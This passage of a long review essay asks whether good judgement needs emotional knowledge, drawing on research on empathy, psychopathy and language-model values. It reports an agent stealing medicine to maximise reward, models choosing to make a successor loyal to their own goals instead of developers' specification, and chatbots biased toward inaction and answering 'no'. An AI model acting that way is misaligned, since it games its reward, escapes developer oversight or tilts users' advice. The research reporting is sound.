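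Deck B causes a different problem. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which healthy players prefer deck B, although it loses as much as deck A. It pays out nine times in ten, so players may be responding to how often they lose rather than how much. If a feeling draws them to deck B, that feeling costs them money. The nurse's hunch about how her patient will cope in a year is similar, because the feedback that would correct it is also rare.

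The task also involves only the player's own money, so it is indirect evidence about moral judgement. A description easily makes up for the missing emotion, because anyone who had read the table would know to choose C or D from the first card, with or without a skin response. Emotion may be most useful for learning from experience before anyone has worked out the rule.

### Bloom's case against empathy

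Many psychologists have given feeling a central place in morality. In *Against Empathy* (2016), a Carnegie Council talk, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues against several of them, including Martin Hoffman, who treats empathy as the core from which a child's morality develops, and Simon Baron-Cohen, who describes evil as the erosion of empathy. By empathy Bloom means feeling what you believe another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it makes people care about whoever is in front of them, but does little for strangers, for people who will suffer later or for large numbers of people.

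*The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) sets out Bloom's case and a similar one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz cites an experiment in which people who read about a woman waiting for medical treatment overwhelmingly chose to move her up the list, ahead of anonymous patients in greater need. Bloom proposes using impartial reasoning to correct such feelings. *This just in*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, quotes him as saying that policy improves when people accept that a hundred deaths are worse than one, even if they know the one person's name.

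Nussbaum's theory predicts this bias. She says that emotions centre on the people and projects that make up one's own life. She grieved for her mother, for example, but not for the other admirable mothers who died that week. A judge who relied on emotion to notice what matters would therefore notice much more about the people close to them than about anyone else.

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy has these faults but think that people can use reason to redirect it. They define empathy as imagining what someone else feels, which people can do deliberately. Most people who expect severe pain this afternoon imagine it vividly, but they barely imagine the same pain a year away. They can reason that next year's pain will be just as bad, and make themselves picture it. In the same way, people can imagine the suffering of one member of a large group and remind themselves that every other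 member's suffering is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect this to reduce the bias but not remove it.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that Bloom has a better motive to offer. He prefers compassion and concern, but people also feel these more strongly for friends and for single, named victims. *Empathy and its discontents*, a commentary on one of his journal articles, adds that his alternative is vague, because he defines compassion differently in different publications. In Bloom's favour, an abstract on the website of the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy reports that when researchers measured empathy and concern on separate scales, concern predicted helping, while empathy either did not predict it or predicted less of it. If that result is sound, concern depends less on empathy than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

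Attachment to particular people or places is also not always a mistake for reason to correct. A daughter who sits with her own dying father instead of a stranger's has not reasoned badly. *Against Empathy*, the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of Bloom's book, observes that people who give to their own town may be acting on a considered belief about what they owe their community.

Bloom's argument is strong against letting empathy decide who gets treatment first, but weaker against the first premise, which concerns noticing. A hospital manager who compares a hundred frightened patients with one patient in pain should count them, but she also needs some idea of how bad the fear is, which she cannot learn by counting.

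### Knowledge of persons

The second premise is that descriptions cannot fully pass on what feeling and acquaintance reveal, if they do reveal things. *Modes of Knowing* (Stump 2009) defends this for knowledge of other people. A baby knows her mother before she can know *that* this person is her mother. Conversely, someone may know that a person is sad because a reliable authority said so, without being able to see the sadness in that person's face. Stump concludes that knowledge of persons is not just a collection of facts about them.

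She thinks people first gain it through what she calls second-person experience, for which she gives three conditions:

1. One person is aware of another as a person.
2. The contact is direct, which means that no third person stands between them.
3. The other person is conscious.

The conditions for second-person experience do not require sight or hearing. Two friends who exchange lively emails have second-person experience of each other, provided that each really is writing to the other. Someone who only hears a colleague report what one of the friends said does not have second-person experience of that friend. Similarly, a doctor doesn't get second-person experience of an absent patient from a face-to-face briefing. Whether an experience is second-personal therefore doesn't depend on whether it comes through text or in person.

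Stump supports her view with psychology and neuroscience from the early 2000s. She cites research that described autistic children as severely impaired in knowing other people, and she attributes this knowledge to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when someone acts and when they see another person do the same thing. She admits that every explanation of autism was contested and that mirror neurons alone could not explain how a baby recognises a person as a person. Her philosophical point does not depend on either theory, since anyone who has read a long reference for a new colleague and then met that person knows that the meeting adds something.

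It is harder to say whether what the meeting adds matters for judgement. Some of it may be facts that a longer reference could have included, such as how she reacts to being interrupted. Stump holds that no reference, however long, could include everything the meeting adds, but an employer might make the same decision with or without what the reference leaves out.

### Experiences nobody can know in advance

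L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, makes a parallel argument about experience. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but that you would have to become one to understand. You cannot know beforehand what it is like, and the change might alter what you care about, so you cannot rely on your present preferences to predict whether you would be glad you accepted.

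She thinks having a first child can be like this. Prospective parents can read research and ask their friends, but in her view nobody can tell them what it will be like for them. She compares the attempt to describing the colour of the sky, without colour words, to someone who has never seen colour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman suggests that people who helped raise a much younger sibling have some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the relevant experience, in which case parenthood would not be transformative for her. This answer protects Paul's claim but makes it hard to tell in advance who cannot know what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks parenthood differs from an evening's babysitting in degree, and that someone with a good imagination can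 use the one to imagine the other.

Nomy Arpaly describes a family that does not believe a depressed relative's account of her depression. Arpaly blames poor imagination combined with overconfidence. The family members trust their own picture of sadness more than what the relative tells them. Someone with no such picture might do better by taking her word for it.

Testimony can mislead people who differ from those giving it. Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who intends to decline one would be wrong to put her chances of a miraculous experience at half. Perhaps nobody knows which characteristics matter for parenthood, so a prospective parent may be unable to tell whose testimony applies to her. The same problem arises when people use their own experience to predict someone else's.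 A mother of three who tells a friend that she will love being a parent is generalising from one case, her own.

Fiction may convey more than testimony. Stump agrees that a story can pass on some knowledge of persons, because it gives readers part of what they would have gained by watching the characters. A plot summary loses this. Her view therefore weakens the second premise considerably, since the limit she describes applies to expository prose, not to writing in general.

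But a story can give readers a vivid sense of a life and be wrong about it. Vampire novels leave many people feeling that they know what it is like to be a vampire, though nobody does. The same caution applies to evidence from parents. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, survey people before and after a birth, partly to find out whether new parents feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise. Parents might feel this strongly even if good novels had already told them most of what they learned. A better test would be whether parents predict other new parents' feelings more accurately than well-read people without children do.

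An adviser may not need to know what an experience is like. A childless midwife, for example, can know that a woman who has not slept for four days needs help tonight. Paul's difficulty arises for someone who wants to choose her own future based on how it will feel.

### People with psychopathic traits

Psychopathy involves shallow emotions, little concern for others and frequent antisocial behaviour. People with psychopathic traits offer a partial test of the argument, because many have heard the moral rules all their lives without having the usual feelings about them. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* counts moral intuition as tacit knowledge, which is why psychologists have struggled to establish exactly what these people lack.

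Researchers commonly ask people whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is not. The psychologist James Blair gave this task to a small group of psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder, and they did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of wrong. One explanation is that, without empathy, they could not see a victim's suffering as a reason why an act is wrong even if the teacher allows it.

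However, they tended to make the mistake of saying that no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. If they had missed the importance of suffering, one would expect them to accept hitting when it was allowed. Instead, they objected even to talking in class when it was allowed. Patients in a secure hospital also have good reason to sound strict, so the result is weak evidence that they did not know the difference between hitting and talking in class.

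Later research has often found little wrong with such people's answers. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* cites several studies in which psychopathy did not impair judgements about harming victims in standard moral dilemmas. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, report that the traits affected what people chose but not what they judged to be right. On that evidence, knowing the norms is enough to answer correctly but does not ensure good conduct.

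Some findings suggest that the answers differ too. *Impact of Psychopathy* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to anyone's distress. It separated physical harm from emotional distress and found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing fear. Most people know a rule against breaking someone's arm, but judging how bad it is to frighten a colleague for a joke depends more on appreciating what the fear is like for him. This is roughly the kind of case where the argument predicts that rules will not be enough.

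Even here, people may recognise the fear but not mind it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate knowledge from personal standards. Researchers gave moral dilemmas to American online workers and asked some whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's understanding of society's norms, they should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that the traits were related to both understanding and personal standards.

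These people also grew up among others, so their case is little evidence about someone who has no acquaintance with people. It is relevant to whether judgement needs feeling or concern, and a person with little of either can apparently still judge familiar wrongs correctly. Good judgement also includes noticing that a situation calls for a verdict, and tests that present a ready-made dilemma do not measure this.

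### Knowing, caring and feeling

Much of the disagreement comes from using "empathy" for three things: knowing what another person feels, caring about it, and feeling it oneself. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* separates understanding someone's feelings from concern for their wellbeing, and notes that scholars still disagree about what empathy includes. Bloom's con man knows what his victim feels and uses that knowledge without caring about him, while a father may care deeply about his teenage son and have no idea what is wrong.

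A person can share someone else's feeling without knowing where it came from or caring about the other person. *What is Sympathy?* gives the example of someone who becomes cheerful at a happy party without being aware that the mood came from the other guests. A definition in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* excludes such cases by counting a feeling as empathy only if the person knows it came from someone else. Persson and Savulescu, following Bloom, point out that sharing a feeling doesn't always lead to care, since a person who cannot bear to watch someone in pain may move to where he can no longer see it.

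Caring can also arise without shared feeling. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* says that sympathy may come from working out another person's point of view. Nurses on a ward probably often come to care about patients this way, since a nurse who felt every patient's terror could not do the job for long.

The argument that good judgement needs emotional and relational knowledge is mainly about what people notice and whether they can convey it in words. Feeling matters in this argument only as one way of learning things. If testimony, fiction or long observation can supply the same knowledge, a person could lack the feeling and still know everything relevant. Caring is different because it affects what a person looks for and what he does with what he finds. A con man who reads more about fear will not become a better adviser, because he doesn't care about the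 people he advises. A kind hospital visitor who reassures every patient about the anaesthetic already cares enough, but needs to know more to see that one of them is really worried about who will feed his dog.

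## Evidence that training data shapes values and judgement

Gaps in the training data could distort a model's advice in at least three ways. For example, a widow might ask a chatbot whether to sell her house and mention that her son has stopped phoning. The advice may rest on a wrong picture of people, such as the assumption that her son thought it over and decided not to call. It may reflect a skewed sense of what matters, and cover house prices at length without asking which friends she would still see after moving. Or it may come from a default manner of reasoning that the model applies everywhere, so that it advises her to wait whatever she asks about.

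Researchers have looked for all three faults by comparing models' answers with people's. These comparisons can show that a model's judgement is flawed, but not that its training data is the cause. Showing the cause requires changing the data while keeping everything else the same, and such experiments are rare because they are expensive.

### Predicting what people will choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict how people choose between gambles. The rational choice in such a task is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs *x*, each multiplied by its probability *p*:

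expected value = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …

For example, a 50% chance of winning $12 has an expected value of $6, which is more than a guaranteed $5, but many people would still take the $5.

The researchers took 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models from 2024 which gamble a participant would pick. Four of the models answered both with and without reasoning step by step first, while Claude 3 Opus answered only with reasoning. The table shows how closely the models' predictions correlated with expected value and with people's real choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

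| Model | Expected value, at once | Expected value, after reasoning | People's choices, at once | People's choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o expected people to choose the gamble with the higher expected value almost every time. Always predicting that gamble would have given a correlation of only 0.48 with people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions were somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.61.

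The excessive rationality appeared only when the models reasoned before answering. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Perhaps a model that reasons calculates the expected values and then assumes the participant did the same. If so, the fault would be in how the model uses its knowledge, and its training data could still contain plenty about how people gamble. When the researchers told GPT-4o that monkeys were making the choices, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

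People make a similar mistake about one another. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For instance, choosing that sweet over two others together suggests a stronger liking than choosing it when it was the only option. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model of a rational chooser. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to language models. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. The models therefore seem to match people's expectations of others more closely than they match people's behaviour.

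This can matter in ordinary advice. The husband in the FACET conversation forgot his anniversary but remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. An adviser who treats every act as a choice would conclude that he cares more about her than about his own wife, while one who knows how people forget things would ask whether a card passed round at work had reminded him of the birthday.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training data may be the cause, because editors remove mistakes and bad logic from books and articles. People may also describe their choices as more reasonable than they were, so that the corpus contains good reasons for decisions made on a whim. The researchers also did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles. They cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were themselves, so human predictions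 might have been too rational as well.

### Newer models and a test of the data

Models have changed since 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly, and reports that models that reason before answering choose more rationally than models that do not. In its illustration of how a model may respond when told to feel afraid, the model reasons that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. The model has evidently learned that frightened people avoid risks, but it treats this as an instruction about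 how to act.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for the process behind the choices of 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people value each version roughly as

value = *a* × quality − *b* × price

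and the situation changes the weights *a* and *b*. Someone who thinks of a jar of jam as a treat gives more weight to quality, and someone who is restocking the cupboard gives more weight to price.

Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. The theory predicts that this happens because people become more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The researchers could estimate these sensitivities for ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. The models reached human-like choices by some other process. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, since no human participants answered the same questions.

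These results concern the models' own answers, not their predictions of other people's choices, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's successors still overestimate how rational people are. A model's own choices are also a poor guide to the quality of its advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that fewer biases do not guarantee better decisions (*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*).

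*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports an experiment that did change the training data. It tested how well the internal representations of a small language model, trained only on made-up arithmetic, could predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were best when probabilities and sums of money occurred in the training problems about as often as in real life. Proportions in the data can therefore affect how well a model represents human choice. That is a reason to take reporting bias seriously, although a small arithmetic model is very different from a chatbot that gives personal advice.

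### Counting the values in preference data

A model could predict people well and still prioritise the wrong things. A chatbot's priorities come partly from preference data, the record of which replies raters chose. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined the values in such data. They drew up a list of seven values from journals in philosophy and related fields. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset, giving each item one value. They agreed closely on the 200 items that all five labelled.

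| Value | Example of a user's request | Share of items, % |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | where to get a flu vaccination | 37.0 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | which branch of the military is largest | 30.8 |
| Duty and accountability | robbing a dentist | 9.5 |
| Civility and tolerance | a racist comparison | 7.6 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | how to feel more comfortable around people | 6.1 |
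| Well-being and peace | how to lose ten pounds | 5.9 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | whether it is acceptable to hit a dog | 3.1 |

The researchers trained a program on these labels and ran it on all of Anthropic's dataset and on two others, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the most common label in all three, covering 78.2% of the WebGPT items and 66.6% of the Alpaca items. "Justice" was the least common in all three, with a low of 0.04% in WebGPT.

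These figures are weaker evidence about values than they seem, because the labels largely follow what the user asked about, as the examples show. People ask chatbots for facts more often than they ask about animal rights, but training a model on many factual questions does not necessarily make it value facts above animal rights.

In Anthropic's data, the program labelled 33.84% of the chosen replies and 33.71% of the rejected ones as wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each as justice. Preference training teaches a model the difference between chosen and rejected replies. If a value is equally common in both, its frequency does not show whether raters favoured it. Finding out would require reading the pairs to see, for instance, whether raters preferred gentle or efficient replies to anxious users. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only the first of the two answers to each question,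 regardless of which one the rater preferred.

The program was also weakest on empathy and well-being, the values most relevant to the worry about emotional knowledge. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being, compared with more than 0.8 for the other values. It read at most 128 tokens of each item, or roughly a hundred words, so it would have missed grief that came up later in a conversation.

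Empathy makes up a small share of the labelled sample, but if that sample is typical, the full Anthropic dataset contains about 10,000 pairs of replies about it. Obi and colleagues caution that an imbalance need not make a model perform badly, and they worry more about the limited variety within the rare categories. They also found poor replies among the replies that raters preferred. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant goes along with it and makes a joke. A handful of such pairs could teach a model more about what raters accept than thousands of questions about the army.

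Preference data may not be the main source of a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. Training on example replies generally set these values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them much. With a specially made preference dataset, the result also depended on the training method, so two developers could use the same data and produce models with different values.

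### Whose values the models reflect

A model's sense of what matters can also suit some communities better than others. *Omissive Bias* (2026) found that 27 models consistently brought up religion less than survey respondents expected them to. The models mentioned it more readily in answers to abstract questions about death or the meaning of life than in answers to practical ones about grief, marriage, family conflict or addiction, even though many people rely on religion most in those practical situations. For example, a widow whose friends are mostly from her church may ask about grief and get a thoughtful answer that never mentions the church.

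The paper provides a fairly direct measurement of a skew in advice about feelings and relationships. People differ in what they expect from models, and an atheist, for example, might welcome the omission. The paper does not try to settle which values models should have.

The models bring up religion when a question is abstract, and FineWeb-Edu's quality filter raises the share of religious pages, so a shortage of religious writing in the corpus is not an obvious explanation. The models may have learned about religion mainly from theology and encyclopedias, which discuss death in general more than a particular family's funeral. Or developers may have trained them not to raise religion with users who have not mentioned it, or raters may have disliked replies that brought it up. The survey results do not show which explanation is right.

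Models also differ less from one another than people do, according to *Rationality Check!* (2025), a set of tests that draws on psychology, economics and game theory. In the same tests, models were more inclined to cooperate than people. Three friends from different families may disagree about whether a woman should forgive her sister. If she asks three chatbots instead, she may get much the same view each time and could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

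### Inaction and the answer "no"

A model with an accurate picture of people and sensible values could still go wrong if it answered every question in the same way. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found two such habits. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as a household deciding whether to save water in a drought.

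The models were more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people, which is both altruistic and a way of doing nothing. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but in 99.25% of cases when it only required leaving things as they were.

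The second habit was answering "no". In a further study with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. If a model says yes to leaving the call in 30% of its answers and yes to staying in 40%, it chooses to leave 30% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The situation is the same in both, so the 30-point gap is a bias towards "no". The average rate of leaving is 45%, which is a slight preference for inaction.

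A third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Am I wrong to go?" instead of "Am I wrong to stay?"

An adviser who has heard only one side of a quarrel is sometimes right to prefer inaction, but caution cannot explain why the advice changes with the wording. Ignorance about feelings cannot explain it either, because the model has the same information about the roommate's distress in both versions.

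To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce these biases, and the likely cause is the particular training used to make a chatbot. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from Meta's attempts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps a model that learns to refuse harmful requests also learns that "no" is usually a safe answer.

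The comparison covers only one family of models. A pretrained model that answered roughly at random would also show no bias, so the result does not mean the pretrained Llama reasons better about roommates. *OMIT the Action* (2026) raises further objections, including that the study's measure of omission bias relies on 13 pairs of scenarios and covers only the conflict between following moral rules and producing the best outcome.

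Results like these can also depend on details of the test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues' study than to most, because they measured the effect of wording on purpose, but the sizes of the biases they found may not carry over to other prompts or newer models. They also did not study whether users follow the models' advice.

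### Changing what a model reads about AI

Post-training may produce some faults and pretraining others. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text can change a model's alignment, meaning how well it acts as developers and users intend. They suspected that models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave.

The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-weight models on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM. They trained one on the ordinary corpus and another on a version with most text about AI, about 9% of the data, filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total, included news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction,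 and explained why the system had made its choice.

The researchers then asked each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not the second.

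| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents, % | New questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% means little. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, and the similar fall on new questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The difference persisted after the models received identical post-training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

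Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to have been trained on examples of bad behaviour before post-training can teach it to avoid such behaviour.

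The researchers acknowledge the experiment's limits. The models are small by current standards, the test consists of single questions with two answers, and the cost of pretraining ruled out repeating each run. The post-training was also simpler than what leading developers use. Still, the experiment varied the training data itself and showed that about 1% of a corpus can change what a model tends to choose.

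### From text about AI to text about feelings

Tice and colleagues varied text about AI, and it is unclear whether text about feelings would work in the same way. Their documents described AI systems, and they tested the model by asking it to answer as one. A widow's diary describes a person, so the model may learn from it how widows feel without learning that an AI assistant should be patient with them. The documents about AI also stated the right choice and the reasons for it, whereas most emotional and relational knowledge is implicit.

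None of these studies varied the share of emotional or relational text in a corpus and then measured the model's values. Wettig and colleagues trained models with more or fewer pages about family and friends, but they tested exam questions and social understanding, not values. These studies therefore provide no direct experimental evidence for or against the claim that missing emotional text distorts a model's values.

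It also isn't obvious which way the effect would go, and this may depend more on what the writing shows people doing than on how much of it there is. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data, their models behaved better, since much of that text described AI systems behaving badly. Personal writing on the web contains patience and kindness, but also grudges, jealousy and bad relationship advice. Adding more of it might teach a model what people care about or to take sides.

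Post-training explains some of the observed faults at least as well as missing text does. It is the most likely source of the biases that Cheung and colleagues found, and *Value Drifts* suggests that much of what a model appears to value comes from the example replies it learns to imitate. If a chatbot tells the widow to wait no matter what she asks, adding more diaries to its pretraining corpus probably wouldn't change this.

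The people who rate replies are another possible cause. They can reward only what they notice, and a rater who sees one conversation at a time cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice to a differently worded question. Liu and colleagues also suggest that preferences collected in chats may reflect what raters expect from a model rather than how people behave. If raters expect people to be sensible, they may prefer a reply that assumes the widow's son has a reason for his silence.

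Comparing a chatbot with its pretrained model can help locate the cause of a fault. If only the chatbot has the fault, post-training probably introduced it. If both have it, the corpus is a more likely cause, but the comparison doesn't show which type of text is responsible. For example, a model that keeps overlooking a widow's neighbours when advising her on selling her house might have been trained on too little text about friendship, or on too many articles about selling houses.

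## Stories, collections of social norms and support conversations

If models have too little knowledge of feelings and relationships, an obvious remedy is to train them on text that contains it. Researchers have tried this with stories, large collections of verdicts on everyday behaviour, and conversations in which one person supports another. Some took the text from the web, some paid people to write it, and lately many have used text generated by other models.

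### The pharmacy errand

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) that a program could learn a society's values from its stories. Programmers cannot list every rule of decent behaviour, but stories show people following and breaking them. R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways* quotes their view that stories contain shared knowledge, examples of good and bad behaviour, and ways of coping with adversity. They started with much plainer stories, which Riedl described to Science Friday as "really kind of procedures", such as how to catch a plane or collect a prescription.

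Their main example is an agent that has to fetch medicine. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions, gaining or losing points, and gradually settling on the actions that earn the most points. If it gains points only for bringing the medicine home and loses points for each step, it will steal the medicine, because stealing takes fewer steps than paying.

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, uses stories to change the points. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how it works:

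1. The system groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing into events, such as withdrawing money, and discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It arranges the events in a tree. Each path through the tree is one acceptable way for the errand to go.
3. Whenever the agent does something that takes it to the next event on a path, it gains 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. Anything else it does costs 1 point.
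4. The agent practises the errand 200,000 times.

According to Discover, Riedl collected pharmacy stories from a crowd of writers, and the program worked out a sequence that included standing in line and handing over the prescription. If 90% of the stories mention paying, the agent earns 9 points for paying and loses 1 for walking out with the medicine, so it does better by paying.

Harrison and colleagues tested the method in a simple computer game with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. They wrote the 213 stories themselves to keep control of the test. The agent learned to get a prescription, withdraw money, ask for the stronger drug, pay for it and go home. If it failed to get a prescription, it bought a weaker drug.

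The researchers then showed people replays of different agents and asked which behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing the medicine home, people chose the story-trained agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times. In 91 comparisons with an agent that copied the behavior of three human players, they chose the story-trained agent 14 times and the other agent 42 times. After a failed examination, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, but the story-trained agent went to the bank in between because this was quicker. The stories allowed either order, so the points the agent earned did not reflect people's apparent preference for finishing one task before starting the next.

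Harrison and colleagues also removed single events from the tree to see what would happen if the system missed one. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either drug.

Storytellers skip what they find obvious, which is a problem when an agent's rewards come from stories. "She picked up her prescription and went home" describes an honest customer, but an agent rewarded only for those two events would have no reason to pay. Using many stories helps, since some writers will mention paying. However, the system measures an event's importance by how many stories mention it, so reporting bias directly affects the agent's rewards.

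### A comic strip that labels itself

Most stories also leave out which behaviour is right, because, as *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) points out, authors often assume that readers already know the norms. Children's stories are an exception. The researchers used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always badly. The character's name therefore provides the label, and nobody has to judge each sentence.

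The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained several programs on half of the sentences to tell good behaviour from bad. The best program, based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, classified 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% without this training. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic strip 81.8% of the time. The program presumably wasn't a better judge of manners than they were, so it may have learned the strip's habits of wording as well as its norms.

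Frazier and colleagues tested whether the program had learned something more general by running it on events from a 1920s handbook of plots for writers and from summaries of science fiction. Its accuracy on the plot handbook was 74.1%. The precision and recall they report imply that about three quarters of these events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored about the same. On science fiction, the best program trained only on the comic strip scored 73.1%, compared with about 63% for always giving the more common label. Further training on labelled examples from each source raised the best scores to 83.8% on the plot handbook and 87.4% on science fiction.

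These tests also left out the hardest cases, because the researchers discarded events when crowdworkers disagreed too much on the label. This removed 345 of 900 events from the plot handbook and 355 of 800 from science fiction. The researchers also asked the crowdworkers whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is not quite the same as whether it would be wrong. For example, a brother who forgives a large debt may surprise everyone without doing anything wrong.

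In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comic-strip program to guide agents in three text games. In one game, a superhero can get information by beating an informant or by doing him a favour, and the violent route is shorter. At each step, the program re-ranked the agent's possible actions by how acceptable it rated their descriptions. The researchers report that agents trained this way behaved more acceptably and more altruistically than agents rewarded only for finishing the task. Unlike the pharmacy agent, these agents did not need stories about their particular task. But the program rates one sentence at a time, so it cannot take earlier events into account.

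### Stories for language models

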